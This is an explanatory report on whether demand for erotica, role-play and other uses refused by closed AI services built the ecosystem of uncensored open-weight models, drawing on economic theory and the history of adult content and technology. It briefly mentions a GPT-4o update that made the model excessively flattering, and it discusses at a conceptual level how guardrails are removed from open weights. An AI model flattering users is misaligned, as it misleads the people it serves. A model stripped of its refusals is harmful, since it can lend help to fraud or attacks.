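# How demand for restricted uses builds the uncensored open-model ecosystem

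## Open models, restricted uses and the claim to be tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that the developer sets during training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A language model uses them to predict text one token (roughly a short word or part of one) at a time, while an image model uses them to turn a written description into a picture. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are open-weight language models. Users can reach closed models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, only through a service the maker controls, and they never hold the weights.

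The difference matters a great deal for guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse or limit some requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how closed developers combine several kinds: training that shapes the model itself, separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and usage policies that the company enforces. Any one layer will sometimes fail, so developers stack them, an approach that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls "defence-in-depth".

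Of the maker's safeguards, only the training comes with the weights. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the filters off and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The maker has no account to suspend and usually no way of knowing. The maker also can't take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI returned to its previous version after an April 2025 update made it excessively flattering. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it published the weights, which people have since copied many times.

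### What the services restrict

Restricted uses are those that mainstream AI services refuse or limit. They range from legal activities to serious crimes, and the reasons for refusing them have little in common.

Lawful adult fiction means sexual stories, or sexual conversations with an invented character, in which everyone depicted is an adult. OpenAI has had trouble deciding how to treat it. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ruled out erotica "except in scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" where it is appropriate (quoted by Slashdot). In October 2025 the company announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, but it shelved the plan indefinitely the following March after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors,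 & advisors revolt* (2026). ChatGPT was still limiting erotic requests in September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Yet OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, contain no general ban on adult fiction, so the policy's prohibitions are a poor guide to what ChatGPT will write. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy barred pornographic content and "erotic chats" outright.

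Role-play is extended interactive fiction in which the model plays a character, such as a detective or a boyfriend. It may or may not be sexual. Guardrails can interfere even with non-sexual role-play, because convincing villains make threats and war stories depict death. Services also restrict role-play to protect younger users. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it detects as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and implied feelings. Services can have difficulty distinguishing an adult's chaste romance with a fictional character from a teenager's attachment to a chatbot, which is one reason rules meant for teenagers may also restrict adults.

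Security professionals need to know how attacks work to find weaknesses in the systems they defend. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on the malicious compromise of computers and networks, which the company prohibits. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* noted that the company still supported the search for vulnerabilities by people with proper consent. But a model that reads only the request cannot verify that consent, so a cautious service will refuse some professionals as well as attackers.

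Non-consensual intimate imagery is sexual imagery of a real person who did not agree to it. When it is made with AI, the picture is usually fabricated. Unlike adult fiction, it has a victim, although the same image model can often produce both. OpenAI prohibits it, and making or sharing it is an offence in many jurisdictions.

The remaining category is plain crime, which covers fraud, malware, preparations for violence, and any sexual material involving children. The mainstream services prohibit all of this. OpenAI also reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

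The word "uncensored" covers all of these uses. In general, an uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered or trained to refuse few requests, but researchers define the category differently. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers models whose guardrails someone deliberately removed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, include any model without proper filtering and ethical safeguards, which takes in some base models whose makers never added guardrails. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched a model hub for keywords including "uncensored" and "unfilter", but also "roleplay", which might appear in the description of a harmless storytelling model.

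Studies vary just as much in how they sort uses. Lin and colleagues list four "cybercriminal activities": hacking, malicious code, adult role-play and adult storytelling. Their total therefore combines people writing lawful love scenes with people writing ransomware. 10a Labs sorts applications by function, with separate categories for general chat, security tools and adult role-play, and separately assesses whether each application is explicitly malicious. This method suits the present question better. Studies count thousands of uncensored models, but these counts cannot show what people want the models for.

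### From a published model to one that runs at home

Hobbyists seldom want a model as its maker releases it. It may be too large for their computers, too bland for fiction, or too quick to refuse requests. They use a chain of tools to adapt it.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Several thousand pages of good dialogue, say, can teach a general-purpose model to stay in character. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and takes several times the memory needed just to run the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on file, the adapter. Suppose that one of the model's many tables of weights, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin tables instead: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16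 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplied together they give a table the same size as W, and the adapted model computes with

W + BA

in place of W. B and A hold 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% of what W holds. An adapter is therefore cheap to train and small enough to pass around, and a user can swap one for another without touching the model underneath.

**Merging** combines the weights of several models into one. In the simplest version, a script takes two models with the same internal layout and averages their corresponding weights. Each new weight is αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, where α sets each model's share. Someone with one model that writes well and another that reasons well can merge them to try to get a model that does both. Merging doesn't need the extensive data preparation that fine-tuning requires, as Lin and colleagues point out, so people with no training data can use it.

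**Guardrail removal** changes a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Sokhansanj distinguishes this from jailbreaking, where a user words a prompt to get around guardrails that are still in place. A provider can patch its service against a known jailbreak, but changes to a model's weights remain in every copy of the altered model.

**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits, and it largely determines whose computer can run a model. To store its weights, a model needs as many bytes of memory as the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. For a model with 8.1 billion weights, that is about 16 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per weight (8.1 billion × 16 ÷ 8) and about 4 GB at 4 bits. The table gives the same calculation for two larger sizes.

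| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 billion | 16.2 GB | 8.1 GB | 4.05 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Actual memory use is somewhat higher, because a quantized file also stores scaling factors and the running model needs working memory for the conversation. A typical gaming graphics card has 8 to 16 GB. At 16 bits, the 8.1-billion-weight model is slightly too large for a 16 GB card, but at 4 bits it fits easily on an 8 GB one. Rounding the weights reduces accuracy somewhat, though Sokhansanj judges that quantized models generally stay good enough for most practical purposes. According to 10a Labs, models with 3 to 8 billion weights are the ones people can most readily run on laptops and consumer graphics cards. A 70-billion-weight model needs an expensive machine to run quickly,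 but software can hold part of it in a computer's ordinary memory and run it more slowly. The model in the bottom row of the table is too large to run on household hardware at any precision.

**Repackaging** means re-uploading a model in a compressed or more convenient format. The most common form is quantizing someone else's model and uploading the result. The person who does this need not have helped make the model.

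**Chat front ends** are the programs in which people type messages and read the replies, while an engine behind them loads the model's weights and does the computation. In role-play, the front end also stores the character's description and the story so far, and sends both to the model each time the user writes, because a language model has no memory of its own between turns. The same kind of program can send a company's product manual instead of a character description.

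**Model hubs** are sites where people publish and download models and adapters. Hugging Face is the main one for language models and held over 700,000 of them by June 2024, according to Lin and colleagues. Civitai is best known for image models and their adapters. Hubs host official releases alongside the fine-tuned, merged, unlocked and shrunken versions that other people make from them.

### The claim in five links

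The restrictions and the tools suggest a five-step causal story, in which refusals by closed services helped build the chain of tools that now serves everyone, including criminals.

1. Closed services refuse some uses that people want.
2. Part of that refused demand moves to open-weight models.
3. The demand motivates people to build tools for adapting, shrinking, combining and unlocking models, or pays them to do so.
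4. The tools serve other purposes too.
5. This puts dangerous capabilities in more hands.

Each link may hold more or less strongly, and the whole claim is only as strong as its weakest link. The last link could also hold without the others. If companies had built the same tools to cut their computing bills, dangerous capabilities might spread just as fast, with demand for erotica playing no part.

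Link 1, on refusals, needs testing even though the policies above make it seem obvious, because a service may not refuse everything its written rules prohibit. If adults who ask a mainstream chatbot for a love scene mostly get one, or get one after rephrasing the request, there is little unmet demand to move elsewhere. The link also weakens whenever a large service loosens its rules.

Link 2 describes what economists would call displaced demand, which moves to another supplier because the first refuses to serve it. But users who are refused may not turn to open-weight models. They can give up, jailbreak the service they already use, or pay for a different closed service with looser rules. Heavy use of open models for adult fiction would not prove the link, because those users may have chosen open models for another reason. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI,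 lists cost, privacy, regulatory compliance, control and sovereignty among the reasons organisations choose open models, and at least cost and privacy also apply to people at home. The strongest evidence against the link would be a service tightening its rules with no sign of users moving to open models afterwards.

Link 3 makes one claim about motive and another about money, and either could be true without the other. A volunteer may write a front end for role-play and never earn anything from it, while a company may sell subscriptions for adult chat and put none of the income into shared tools. Evidence that the main tools came from university or corporate laboratories working on other problems would count against the link, as would evidence that people with restricted uses mostly download and seldom contribute. A harder test is whether a tool would have appeared at about the same time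 without them, since plenty of people want to run a large model on a small computer. Role-players may have improved and popularised tools they did not invent, which would be a real contribution but a smaller one than the claim suggests.

Link 4 describes a spillover, a benefit to users who did not pay for or ask for the thing that was built. The spillover should differ from tool to tool. A quantization program works the same way on any model, while an adapter that imitates one fictional character is useless to a hospital. If the tools that restricted uses supported most were narrow, with few users or little code in common with the rest of the field, link 4 would fail even if links 1 to 3 held.

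Link 5 depends on what "dangerous" means. A dangerous capability is the ability to give real help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons, beyond what the user could do anyway. *Guardrails Under Test* separates a model's capability from its willingness to help, and defines "uplift" as what the model adds beyond what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources. Removing guardrails changes willingness, which is usually measured by the compliance rate, the share of test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A model can score 100% while giving confident, useless answers.

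In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, but the comparison is between the best of each kind, and the largest open models are far too big for a home computer. *Guardrails Under Test* treats that as only a logistical obstacle, because somebody with enough hardware could run a large unlocked model and sell access to it. Evidence against link 5 would include tests in which uncensored models of the size people run at home help no more than a web search does, case records in which criminals mostly turn to closed services, and signs that the people able to misuse a large model could have unlocked it without any help from hobbyists.

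## What economic theory predicts

Links 2 to 4 of the claim rest on arguments economists developed for other industries. They argue that customers refused by one seller go to another, that people invent things when they can make money from them or badly need something nobody sells, and that once someone has paid to develop software, everyone else can have it for free. Some of the premises behind these arguments fit AI models poorly.

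### Where refused customers go

*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) models displaced demand on social media. Each user likes posts within some range and dislikes the rest. The platform decides which range to allow and removes people who post outside it. Everyone else stays as long as their pleasure from the posts they like outweighs their annoyance at the others. If a user gains 1 from each post they like and loses b from each they dislike, they stay while liked posts make up at least b/(1 + b) of what they see.

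The same arithmetic works for a chatbot, with answers and refusals in place of posts. A user who finds a refusal as annoying as an answer is useful (b = 1) will tolerate refusals on up to half their requests. One who finds it nine times as annoying (b = 9) will leave once refusals pass 10%. A service that refuses to write love scenes can therefore keep most novelists, who ask for them only occasionally, but will lose users who want little else. Leaving a chatbot is easier in one respect than leaving a social network, because users have no friends there to leave behind, but running an open-weight model takes suitable hardware and some patience.

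A user who is refused may also only need to try a different model. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that 21 models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests, though refusal rates for erotica could vary less. Habit also keeps people on closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers large switching costs because users still pay several times the open-model price for closed models.

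Researchers have measured displacement under American age-check laws. Since January 2023, Louisiana and more than 20 other states have required sites with substantial adult content to verify visitors' ages. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) designed a comparison of Google searches in those states with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other places used to estimate what searches would have been without the law. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, by Ross, Musquera and Sanderson, reports that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest compliant site had fallen by 51%, while searches for a large site that ignored the laws had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, by 23.6%. The Phoenix Center, a US policy institute, replicated part of this and found that the extra VPN searches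 lasted about 20 weeks, while searches for free pornography showed no sign of falling back.

The percentages don't give the share of people who moved, since each is relative to its own starting level. This is also about the easiest kind of displacement, because a free substitute is a click away. When moving takes more effort, fewer people do it. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, from Reddit to sites of their own. Fewer people posted on the new sites, but each posted more on average, largely because the people who moved had already been more active. If chatbot users behave similarly, refusals lead a small group of enthusiasts to open models, and these are also the people most likely to build something.

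Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, applies the displacement argument to policy, claiming that restricting open-weight models without a supervised alternative would push demand into channels that nobody can audit. The paper's evidence includes a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is good evidence that people evade bans, but these employees turned to public AI services, not open-weight models. Gomes also does not estimate how much demand would move.

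### Building for profit and building for oneself

Link 3 needs a reason for someone to make the tools. The most familiar one is profit. In the model of Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, any firm can do research on any type of drug, and whoever has the best drug of its type collects the profit until a rival improves on it. Firms keep entering until research no longer pays, at which point new drugs arrive at the rate

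n = δπ − r

or not at all if that is negative. Here π is the yearly profit from having the best drug, which rises in proportion to what patients spend, δ is the productivity of research and r is the interest rate. A bigger market therefore brings more new drugs, and a market below a certain size brings none.

Testing whether larger markets lead to more innovation is hard because good drugs create their own markets. Acemoglu and Linn therefore used the ageing of the baby boom generation, which enlarged the market for middle-aged people's drugs and shrank the market for young people's, regardless of which drugs were being developed. A 1% increase in a category's potential market, meaning the size that population and income alone would imply, was associated with about 6% more new drugs of all kinds, 4% more non-generic drugs and 4–6% more drugs with a new active ingredient. The same increase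 was associated with a rise of about 4% in the actual market, so innovation was roughly proportional to actual spending. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* found a much weaker response, 2.5% more new treatments for a 10% larger market, and put most earlier estimates at around 5% for the same increase.

This model is hard to apply to open-model tools because its drug firm has a patent, whereas anyone can copy a freely licensed quantization program. The program's price therefore falls to the cost of copying, π falls to zero, and the equation predicts no innovation. The market-size argument can explain why a company builds tools to sell subscriptions to adult chat, but not why a volunteer would write a role-play front end and give it away.

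Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, explains volunteer work with the concept of "lead users", which he introduced in 1986, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Customer-Inventor Revolution*. Lead users have a need before the wider market does and would gain a lot from meeting it, so they build a solution themselves. Von Hippel (2005) argues in *Democratizing Innovation* that this is common among both firms and individuals. In one survey described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The User Innovation Revolution*, more than a third of extreme-sports club members had developed or modified equipment. Many lead users then publish what they made. They weren't planning to sell it, and publishing can bring them reputation and improvements from other people.

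Usually a manufacturer notices a good user design, refines it and takes over the market. Refusals may interrupt this process. If mainstream AI companies won't serve erotic role-play, hobbyists have to keep maintaining their own software, and they may get good at it. That would make refused users unusually productive lead users.

But lead users aren't necessarily people whose requests a model has refused. A doctor who can't send patient records to an outside company has just as good a reason to run a model locally, as does a programmer on a train with no internet connection. Under the theory, people also have a reason to build only what they need themselves, so it explains a chat front end or an adapter better than a general tool that must work on hundreds of models and graphics cards.

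### Costly to write, free to copy

Software and model weights are non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. Von Hippel sets three conditions for freely published information to become a commons: some people know something that others don't, some of them are willing to reveal it, and others have a use for it. Guardrail removal easily meets all three. Many users lack the skill and incentive to remove guardrails themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but they can download a model that someone else has already modified.

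Spillovers also run in more than one direction, so it is hard to tell who is subsidising whom. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that volunteers' tools, datasets and fine-tuning techniques often enrich the closed laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that improvements in closed systems also often inform open-source research. Role-players may have gained more from the rest of the field than they contributed to it.

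An example with invented numbers shows how demand for restricted uses could produce a tool that benefits everyone. Suppose that a program for running large models on home computers takes $100,000 of programmers' time to write. Role-players whose stories the closed services refuse will contribute $120,000 in total, counting subscriptions, donations and the value of unpaid work. Fifty thousand students would each get $8 worth of use from the program but won't pay anything. The role-players' contributions cover the cost, so somebody writes the program. Because copies are free, the students gain $400,000 in total. Without the role-players, nobody would write the program and the students would gain nothing.

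Now add some law firms that want to keep client files off other companies' servers. Call the role-players' contribution R, the firms' contribution P and the cost F. Somebody writes the program if R + P is at least F, and the role-players are decisive only when

P < F ≤ R + P.

With F at $100,000, the cases come out as follows.

| Role-players put in | Firms put in | Role-players' share | Program exists? | Without role-players? | Role-players decisive? |
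|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $0 | 100% | Yes | No | Yes |
| $120,000 | $60,000 | 67% | Yes | No | Yes |
| $120,000 | $100,000 | 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| $15,000 | $90,000 | 14% | Yes | No | Yes |
| $15,000 | $60,000 | 20% | No | No | No |

Restricted demand stops being decisive once the firms would cover the cost without it. Its share of the funding is a poor guide to whether they would. Role-players can be dispensable when they supply 55% of the funds and essential when they supply 14%. Even excellent figures on adult chatbot spending would not show whether that demand is decisive without an estimate of what everyone else would have paid.

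Some large customers now also want open models for unrestricted uses. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that some US firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money. Meta has claimed that developers can run its largest Llama 3.1 model on their own infrastructure for about half the cost of using GPT-4o. People who want a private coding assistant need much the same software for shrinking and running models as people who want a private AI girlfriend.

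That may not have been so in the early years, and timing changes the answer. Suppose the law firms would put in $20,000 in the first year and double the sum every year after that. They could pay for the program alone in year four, when they reach $160,000. The role-players can pay for it in year one. What restricted demand contributes in that case is a three-year head start. (People make a similar argument about pornography and video recorders, which buyers also wanted for taping television.)

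Restricted demand is therefore most likely to pass the counterfactual test (the tool would not have appeared at about the same time without it) when a tool takes a lot of money or work to build, appears early, or is of little interest to other paying groups. By contrast, if one person can write a training script in a week, almost any group of users could have prompted it.

The example leaves out a lot. Real tools improve gradually, and role-players may not contribute if they expect the law firms to pay.

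### Models of release, fine-tuning and safety rules

Economists and computer scientists have built several formal models of open AI, but most don't include users who are refused service. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), a maker and a fine-tuner first agree how to split the revenue. The maker then brings the model to some level of performance, and the fine-tuner can improve it, free-ride by selling it as it is, or abstain. In the paper's illustration, they agree on an 80:20 split, the maker brings performance to 21, the fine-tuner raises it to 25, and they receive revenue of 20 and 5. A use goes unserved only when serving it is unprofitable, never because someone turns down a willing customer.

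A hobbyist who downloads weights signs no such agreement, so the maker's share is zero, and in this game a maker with no share invests nothing. Later economic models include other motives for releasing weights. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), an open maker can gain reputation, shift hosting costs onto users and benefit from community improvements. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a way to win business customers by making a model cheaper to adapt, at the risk of making a rival's model cheaper to adapt as well. It cites Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models. In both papers, users don't differ in what they want to ask for, and the maker refuses none of them. These results count somewhat against the claim that demand for restricted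 uses builds the uncensored ecosystem, because companies have reasons to publish the underlying models even without that demand.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety to the fine-tuning game. If all costs and revenues are set to 1, revenue is split evenly and there is no regulation, the maker brings safety to 0.25 and the fine-tuner raises it to 0.5. If a regulator requires 0.49 from the fine-tuner alone, the maker can stop spending on safety because the fine-tuner has to reach 0.49 anyway. Safety then ends up at 0.49, slightly lower than with no rule. This result depends on fine-tuners who can only add safety and on customers who pay more for it. Guardrail removal breaks both assumptions. To include it, the model would need fine-tuners who can reduce safety and some customers who pay them to do so.

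*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) is closer to the five-link story. When a closed firm raises its price, some of its business customers switch to an open rival, and their work on the open model improves it in later periods. If the closed firm refused requests instead of raising its price, the same process would cover links 2 and 3. But the paper's economic model assumes that customers who switch contribute, and a person chatting privately doesn't improve the open model unless they publish something.

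*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the delay for users who are shut out when a laboratory withholds a powerful model. Each group finds a substitute at a random time with its own yearly rate, and its average wait is one divided by that rate. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The rates for separate routes add up, so one could treat hobbyists' uncensored models as an extra route. If they added 0.5 to each group's rate, the sophisticated adversary's average wait would fall from 1.05 years to 0.69, while that of an opportunist who started at 0.05 would fall from 20 years to 1.8. Theory therefore suggests that if these models do spread danger, they help unskilled people most.

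Commey also assumes that removable safeguards on an open model deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%. Lawful adult users are not counted separately, only as part of a general benefit from access. More importantly, the 62% is fixed. If demand for erotica makes it profitable to publish unlocked copies, opportunists no longer have to remove the safeguards themselves, and the figure should fall.

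### The size of each effect

The directions these arguments predict are mostly plausible, but the arguments don't show how large the effects would be. Suppose that restricted uses make up 30% of spending on open-model tools and then vanish. If innovation is proportional to spending, as Acemoglu and Linn's results imply for drugs, there will be 30% fewer new tools. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* finds a weaker response, which would mean about 9% fewer (1 − 0.7^0.25). Nobody knows whether either estimate holds for software that volunteers give away.

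Such inputs can greatly affect which policy is best. In Commey's results, keeping the model under the laboratory's control is the best policy in 7.7% of cases when the inputs vary over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they vary over wide ones.

The effect of displacement is just as uncertain. Suppose closed services refuse a million people. If 20% of them move to open models and 1% of those build something, the ecosystem gains 2,000 builders. If 2% move and 0.1% of those build something, it gains 20. Both outcomes fit the theory, and even 20 builders could be enough to produce a chat front end, since one person can write one.

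## The historical record on adult content and new technology

People often say that pornography drives technology, citing video recorders, France's Minitel and the web. If they are right, link 3 of the claim about open models becomes more believable, because adult demand would have a record of paying for things that everyone else later used. *Pornography Drives Technology* (Johnson, 1996), a law journal essay, states the idea about as strongly as anyone has. It credits pornographers with advancing new media from movable type to paperbacks, cable television and the Internet, and calls pornography "a positive good" because it encourages people to experiment. Johnson was arguing against Internet censorship, which is a reason to check the examples.

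The claim that adult content "drives" new technology could mean that adult buyers paid for a technology while it was still expensive, that adult firms invented part of it, or that it would have failed or come much later without them. The early buying is fairly well documented. Adult firms did invent some web technology, though less than their supporters claim. It is much harder to find a technology that would have failed without adult buyers or firms.

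### Videotape

Explicit tapes went on sale in the United States in 1977, a year before Hollywood films, according to American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation*, which summarises a 1998 article by the historian Jonathan Coopersmith. At first X-rated titles outsold all other recorded tapes put together, but by the mid-1980s their share was under 25%. Lennon's *Report on Home Video* (1980), written for the Canadian government, cites 1979 research by the polling company Gallup that put X-rated films at 60% of sales of recorded programmes. Lennon doesn't give Gallup's sample size or say whether it was counting cassettes or dollars.

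The same Gallup research found that prerecorded programmes were not yet enough reason to buy a recorder. Most owners wanted to record television. When the ratings company Arbitron surveyed 300 of them in autumn 1978, 53.3% said they had bought the machine to record programmes while they were at work or asleep. The sample wasn't random, and some people would hesitate to tell an interviewer they had bought a recorder to watch pornography.

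Sales figures support the same conclusion, though. Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films* gives the numbers of recorders and cassettes sold to American dealers, and puts adult films at 14% of wholesale volume in 1983. With Gallup's 60% for 1979, these figures give a rough estimate of how many adult cassettes the dealers bought.

| | 1979 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
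| Video recorders | 0.5 million | 4.1 million |
| Blank cassettes | 10 million | 57 million |
| Recorded cassettes | 2.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Adult share of recorded cassettes | 60% | 14% |
| Adult cassettes (estimate) | 1.6 million | 1.3 million |
| Adult share of all cassettes (estimate) | 12% | 2% |

Sales of adult cassettes hardly changed, while sales of other recorded cassettes grew about eightfold. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. The estimate leaves out pirated copies, including any adult films people copied on to blank tapes. The estimate also understates viewing, because by 1983 shops rented out far more tapes than they sold.

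Patchen Barss argues in *The Erotic Engine* that adult buyers mattered out of proportion to their numbers. In a passage quoted in Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech*, he says that fewer than 1% of American households owned a recorder in 1979, and that adult buyers' willingness to pay top prices for machines and tapes kept the market viable for manufacturers and local rental shops. This is plausible for the shops, since adult films were most of what they had to sell, but less so for the manufacturers. By Waterman's figures, dealers spent $1.3 billion on recorders, $304 million on blank cassettes and $270 million on recorded cassettes in 1981. Even if half of the spending on recorded cassettes went to adult films, that was only 7% of the total. Adult films could have kept the manufacturers going only if many people bought recorders to watch them, which Gallup's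 finding makes doubtful.

Hollywood held back from home video at first because it feared piracy, but not for long. Most of the tapes on offer at a big electronics trade show in summer 1979 were adult titles, but Columbia Pictures was there too. The film industry's home video revenue rose from $280 million in 1980 to $5.1 billion in 1990, according to *The Brave New Ancillary World*. Cable television also helped sell video recorders. Recorder sales quadrupled within days when cable reached Oklahoma City, according to a trade journal that Lennon cites.

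Electronics companies such as Sony and JVC, not adult firms, developed the video recorder and the cassette. By early 1980, adult firms had found a cheaper way to make films by shooting them on tape specifically for home viewing. But their main contribution was to give the first video shops some stock, perhaps a year or so before Hollywood would have.

### VHS against Betamax

The best-known version of the saying is that pornography decided the contest between two incompatible videocassette formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS. The Independent's *An age-old trade at the cutting edge* counts VHS among the winners that pornographers "unerringly picked". A 2007 trade-show report quoted in Religion & Liberty Online's *Porn drives tech?* went further and said VHS won especially because the adult industry preferred it. In the usual telling, Sony kept pornography off Betamax, so buyers chose VHS.

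Barss looked into the story and concluded it was a myth. Sony's policy applied only to material Sony itself produced, and other companies released plenty of adult films on Betamax. If customers could get adult films in both formats, those films can't explain why one format won. The Internet History Podcast, which is otherwise enthusiastic about pornography's influence, also calls the story false.

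Adult producers preferred VHS, as did almost everyone else. Early Betamax cassettes held one hour, half as much as VHS cassettes. Esquire Middle East's *Is it true that the adult video market was the deciding factor?* mentions that football fans could record an entire game on VHS, and gives prices of $1,280 for a VHS recorder and $2,000 for a Betamax. VHS took 40% of the business in its first year. It also had more manufacturers. Lennon's report lists 13 brands of VHS recorder and six of Beta. By early 1980 Betamax could record about five hours to VHS's six, but VHS was already ahead in the market.

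The story's origin is unclear, but it may have lasted because each part is nearly true. Sony did have a policy against pornography, early VHS tapes were often X-rated, and VHS did win.

### Minitel and the telephone

Minitel was an online service that the French state telephone authority, the DGT, launched in the early 1980s. Households used it through a small text terminal, which the DGT gave them free. *Computers and Sex in the 1980s (Minitel)* (Greenspun, 2018) quotes Mailland and Driscoll's history of the service, which says that messaging services accounted for up to 50% of all traffic. Some of those messages were presumably not sexual. American Heritage puts sexual traffic at between a third and a half in the early years, and says it became less important as people found other uses for Minitel.

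Users paid by the minute, so sexual conversation brought in a lot of money. The top 20 sites had 85% of the "pink" connections. Companies spent heavily on advertising because it was so important to be noticed, and by the late 1980s their service codes were on billboards, buses and television all over Paris.

The adult sites didn't design the privacy that made their business work, however. The phone bill showed only total connection time, not which services a customer had used, and the services couldn't see who was calling. The DGT had built the system that way partly to reassure the public after regional newspapers compared Minitel to Big Brother. The sites' own contributions were more modest, such as a button on some of them that users could press to bring up a respectable-looking page when their boss walked past.

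It is hard to say whether Minitel would have become popular without sex. Similar home text services did poorly in most other countries, and *From Information to Communication* tries to explain why France was the exception. It also mentions that Prodigy, an American service run by Sears and IBM, had 900,000 subscribers by 1991, so people elsewhere did eventually go online. Free terminals explain France's early start at least as well as sexual messaging does. Sexual messaging probably did more to keep people connected and paying once they had a terminal.

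In the 1950s, when an answering machine cost about $800, prostitutes were its main home users, according to the historian David Morton, cited in American Heritage. Commercial phone sex started in 1982, after American regulators ended the phone company's monopoly on recorded messages. Local opposition pushed the business from local numbers to long-distance ones, and finally abroad. By 1996 an estimated 1.5% of international calls were pornographic, and the business was worth $2 billion a year.

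International phone sex lines are a good example of displaced demand, and some of the money they brought in went into telephone networks. Small, poor countries charged high rates for the calls, split the proceeds with the sex lines and forwarded the callers to operators elsewhere, most often in Toronto. The Pacific island of Niue ended up with 10,000 phone lines, four for every inhabitant. Frederick Lane, a lawyer who wrote a book on the pornography business, argues that callers in rich countries helped small nations build the networks they needed to attract other trade.

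But a line that forwards an American's call to Canada isn't much use to an islander. Guyana got up to 40% of its national income from incoming calls, but that figure covers all incoming calls, not only those to sex lines. Phone sex mostly needed a country that would take the calls, and it didn't need new technology.

### Bulletin boards and the web

Before the web, people with modems dialled into bulletin boards, which were often one enthusiast's computer full of files. Most were free, but the Internet History Podcast reports that the paid boards together took in $100 million a year at their height. It credits pornography for this but gives no breakdown. One board, Event Horizons, grossed more than $3.2 million a year by 1993 and employed ten people just to scan and upload photographs. Some boards let users download four bytes for every byte they uploaded, so people who wanted pictures had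 to supply some.

The most famous statistic from this period is badly misleading. In July 1995 Time reported that 83.5% of the images on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, were pornographic. The figure came from Martin Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Time's *Online Erotica* also said that pornographic image files made up only about 3% of Usenet messages, and that Usenet was 11.5% of Internet traffic. *Census and Property* cites an estimate that such material made up about half of 1% of all Internet communications. R Street Institute's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power* recalls that the lawyer Mike Godwin compared Rimm's method to surveying adult bookshops in Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble. The podcast still repeats the 83.5% figure without this context.

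Claims about money need similar care. *Pervasive, Popular, Profitable, and Private* says that pornography "arguably sustains the Internet" and puts the size of the American industry at $10 billion in 2000. Most of that was not online. *Red Light States* (Edelman, 2009) reproduces a trade publication's table for 2006, in which the Internet accounted for $2.8 billion of $12.8 billion, less than video sales and rentals. The table's categories add up to $12.9 billion, so these numbers are also approximate.

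Adult sites did pay early for the technology behind online commerce. Most people didn't trust websites with their card numbers until about 1998, but customers of adult sites were already paying $20 to $30 a month or more. Adult sites made up a large share of the early customers of CyberCash, one of the first online payment companies. They were also among the first to take card payments over SSL, an encryption standard. Both technologies were developed by mainstream companies, CyberCash's payment system by CyberCash itself and SSL by the browser company Netscape.

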